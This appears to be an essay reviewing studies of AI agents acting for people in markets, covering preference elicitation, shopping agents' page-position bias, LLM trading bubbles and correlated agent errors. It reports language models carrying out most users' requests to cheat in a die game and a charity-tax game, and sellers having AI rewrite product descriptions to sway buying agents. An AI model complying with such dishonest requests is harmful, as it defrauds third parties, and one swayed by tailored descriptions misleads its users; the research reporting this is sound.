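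Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared giving an AI agent a person's instructions with giving it the person's past choices. In the study, 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose from similar pairs on their behalf. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received only the instructions. The participants then chose from the new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare their answers with the agents'.

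The agent that saw past choices matched 74 percent of participants' new choices, and the agent with written instructions matched 71 percent. The difference is less than half a choice out of 13, but seeing just two past choices was enough for an agent to do as well as the one with instructions. The main difficulty seems to have been writing the instructions, because when an AI system in the participants' position wrote them, the agent that followed them did about as well as the one that saw past choices.

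Past choices had the largest advantage for people who often violated expected utility theory. Someone might prefer a certain $24 to a 75 percent chance of $36, yet prefer a 15 percent chance of $36 to a 20 percent chance of $24. The second pair divides both probabilities by five, which under the theory should not change her preference. She may not realize she chooses this way, and so leave it out of her instructions. An agent that relied on those instructions might then make purchases that fit the theory better than her own choices would.

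People also did not reliably recognize which method worked better for them. Ellis and Huang let each participant pick one of the two agents, and the share who picked the more accurate one was not significantly above 50 percent.

Errors in representing a person may matter more when options have many features than when they have few, as lotteries do. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Liang in which AI "clones" look for a match on people's behalf. A clone can search an unlimited number of candidates, but it represents its owner with small errors. If enough traits matter, the owner does better by meeting just two people herself than by relying on the clone.

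### Preferences the user doesn't have yet

Instructions and past choices can convey only preferences that someone already has. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) give the example of a new hiker who asks an agent for boots. She can state her size and budget, but she has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects where she can safely walk. Asking her what depth she wants won't help, so the agent has to explain it or show her examples.

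In a small study, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People could state a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after an explanation.

The researchers then tested five language models as shopping agents for simulated users who started with few preferences. Each agent talked to the user for up to five turns and recommended five items, and the user picked one. No model led users to the right item more than 56 percent of the time in any product category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 percent of the time when it knew all of a user's preferences in advance, but users ended up with the right item only 27.6 percent of the time when it had to help them form those preferences.

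Each of these simulated users had a target item, which fixed their preferences before the conversation started, so an explanation could help them discover a preference but not change it. With a real hiker, the agent's choice of what to explain may affect what she comes to want. If it tells her about lug depth and never mentions weight, she may buy heavy boots with deep treads and be pleased with them. Her preferences would then be closer to the complete preferences that economic theory assumes, so the form of the model would describe her more accurately. If the agent had predicted that she would want deep treads, its estimate would also have come true.

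### What shopping agents buy

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, and asked three AI models to buy something suitable for a typical person. They then fitted the logit model to the purchases, with position as part of each product's utility.

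All three agents favored the top row. In the logit model, being there was worth 1.22 units of utility for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the first two, a seller who moved up a row could roughly double the price without losing sales. By comparison, when researchers moved Google's top search result down one place for human users, it lost the equivalent of 0.87 units. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effect persisted when they received a plain list of products instead of a page.

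The agents otherwise behaved sensibly, preferring low prices and high ratings, and were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers. But when products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 percent of the time. When one product was instead rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29 percent of the time. Newer models in the study generally made fewer such mistakes than older ones, so current agents may do better.

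These results give some reason to doubt that delegation brings markets closer to theory. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row, and its purchases shifted substantially between products. A store would record this as a change in demand even though customers' own preferences had not changed.

Sellers can also adapt to the agents. Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal more to the buying agent, without inventing any features. In a quarter of cases, the new description produced a significant increase in market share, with a maximum of 24 percentage points for a phone cover. Banks did something similar when they built debt packages to suit the rating agencies' software. If sellers write for the agents, their descriptions may become a worse guide to the products, so people's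 reliance on the agents may make the agents' judgments less accurate.

Guo and colleagues model a market in which shopping software makes no mistakes. Shoppers who compare products themselves give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out. An assistant shows each shopper the two products that are best for her and lets her choose, while an agent picks the best one for her. With an agent, demand follows the standard theory exactly, even though the shoppers' own bias is unchanged.

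The assistant can leave some shoppers worse off even though it ranks the products correctly. Suppose a shopper used to pay $62 for a blender worth $100 to her, when the alternative was much worse. The assistant now shows her the same blender for $60 beside one that costs $40 and is worth $75 to her. The price difference stands out, so she buys the cheaper one and gains $35, down from $38. An agent buying for her would choose the better blender, and she would gain $40. But sellers may charge more in response to agents, because shoppers who undervalued quality had been holding prices down.

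### Traders that have read the textbook

Laboratory markets have long been useful for observing how people depart from economic theory. In one common design, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 each round with equal probability, and cash earns 5 percent interest. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5 percent of 14, and the experimenters buy back every share for 14 at the end, so a share is always worth 14. Human traders still tend to push the price far above 14 before it crashes.

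*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 human markets of this kind with markets in which every trader was a copy of the same language model. In the human markets, the average price typically missed the share's true value of 14 by about 21. The error was less than 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o and about 5 for GPT-3.5, whose price rose steadily and never crashed. When six models traded together, prices stayed near 14 in two of three markets, and the third had a smaller bubble than the human markets.

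Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran a similar market with 14 models and found more humanlike behavior. The models tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost it, and they expected recent price trends to continue. These biases contributed to bubbles. Instructions designed to suppress them made the bubbles smaller, and instructions designed to amplify them made the bubbles larger.

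However, the models in this study were closer to theory than people are in how they acted on their beliefs. Investors' stated expectations are only weakly related to what they buy, whereas the models' trades followed their own forecasts much more closely. A market of such agents can therefore fit the assumption that people act on their beliefs, even if the agents' beliefs are wrong.

The two studies used different models and instructions, so they don't necessarily conflict. Hadfield and Koh point out that language models are trained on economics textbooks as well as accounts of how people really behave, and Ouyang and Sui suggest that the models learned investors' habits from such accounts. If so, economic theory can influence a market through the text used to train the models that trade in it. Black's price sheets had a similar effect in Chicago, but his subscribers knew they were using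 a theory. Confirming that the textbooks influence the models would require training otherwise identical models with and without them.

### Dealing with someone else's agent

In all these markets, the software's behavior could change while people stayed the same. But people may behave differently when someone else's agent makes the decisions. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five games for money. Sometimes ChatGPT decided for the other player, who still received the winnings.

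| Behavior | When a person decided for the other side | When ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in a game where it pays if both do | 76% | 70% |
| Made the most common choice when both had to match | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), estimated that these changes reduced average payoffs by 6 percent. Letting people personalize the decisions ChatGPT made for them didn't help.

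Only the lower offers and reduced cooperation look like a move towards homo economicus. People matched the other player's choice less often when that player was ChatGPT, although someone who cares only about money would still want to match it. They also demanded slightly more before accepting an offer from ChatGPT, whereas homo economicus would accept any offer above zero. People said they found the AI less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, so doubts about what it would do probably explain part of the change.

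When people didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did with humans, even though they expected others to delegate. Players delegated 41 percent of these decisions. The reaction therefore seems to require knowing that an AI is making the particular decision. It might fade as people get used to such agents, but prior experience with ChatGPT didn't significantly reduce it.

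Earlier research had found similar effects with simpler software. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a survey by March of more than 90 experiments, in which people tended to be more selfish when computer players were present. In the paper's own experiment, however, delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

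### Asking an agent to cheat

Delegation can also change what people are willing to have done on their behalf. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. The true rolls were worth 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a program do it. Those who delegated gave the program explicit rules, chose one of three sets of training examples, or set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

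| How people reported | Share who were fully honest | Share expected if they chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% | Almost 0% |
| By writing rules | About 75% | Almost 0% |
| By choosing training examples | About 50% | 33% |
| By setting a goal | About 15% | 14% |

Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they can avoid spelling out the lie. With the dial, a participant states a goal and the program decides which rolls to misreport. The comparison with random choice, which isn't part of their analysis, is a reason for some caution about the 15 percent. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who set it carelessly would probably count as a cheat. However, the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

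A purely selfish player with no fear of punishment would report ten sixes. Hardly anyone came close to this when reporting in person, but many people asked for at least some cheating when they could set it as a goal on a dial. The dial therefore moved the reports closer to what economic theory predicts. This doesn't mean that participants had become more selfish. In later experiments, 74 percent of participants said, after trying both reporting and delegating, that they would rather do such a task themselves in future.

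Those later experiments used plain-language instructions, and people asked for no more cheating from a language model than from a human agent in the die game. In a second game, where declared income was subject to a tax that went to the Red Cross, they asked the model to declare 82.9 percent of their income and the human to declare 85.0 percent. The agents differed much more in how often they complied. Humans carried out about 25 to 40 percent of requests to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing. Four language models, the newest from 2024, carried out about 95 percent in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game. Adding an explicit ban on cheating to the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance the most. Even if people's requests stayed the same, delegating more of them to such agents would make markets more like those in a theory where nobody has scruples.

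### When many people use the same agent

Models of choice often assume that one person's errors are independent of another's, so that the errors largely cancel out in a crowd. Suppose 10,000 travelers a day each choose at random between two equally good hotels. On about 95 percent of days, each hotel will get between 4,900 and 5,100 of them. If the travelers use similar agents and any two travelers' choices have a correlation of only 0.01, the range widens to roughly 4,000 to 6,000. If they all use the same agent and it makes the same choice for everyone, one hotel gets all 10,000.

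The model's estimate that each traveler has an even chance of choosing either hotel is still correct. But its assumption that travelers choose independently becomes less accurate as more people use the agent, which is counterperformativity in the model's form. Hadfield and Koh explain that when agents make mistakes about what their owners want, prices can still reflect people's wants as long as each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If a model is biased towards the top row of a page, its mistakes don't average out to zero, and when many people use the same model, the mistakes aren't independent either.

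Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, expect agents to make demand more uniform because leading models learn from similar data, and they ask what would happen if large numbers of agents updated at once. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, models risk in financial markets as depending on how varied the agents are, how closely their trades are linked and how much infrastructure they share. Neither paper tests these ideas on a real market. The portfolio insurance of 1987 is a precedent, since the method became dangerous when many funds followed it.

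Similarity among agents is sometimes harmless. In the experiment by Henning and colleagues, 20 identical copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the price close to its true value because they shared a good estimate of that value. Agents can also differ more than their common origins suggest. In the mock store, Claude Sonnet 4 bought one fitness watch 45 percent of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25 percent of the time. The risk is greatest when most people use one model and it makes a mistake that nobody profits from correcting.

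Agents that apply for jobs may already be defeating their own purpose, even when they make no mistakes. Shahidi and colleagues report that applying has become so easy that many firms now receive several times as many applications as in earlier years. An agent that applies for every suitable job may be right that one more application takes its owner almost no effort. But if every applicant has such an agent, employers can't read most of the applications they receive, and each one is worth less than the agent assumed.
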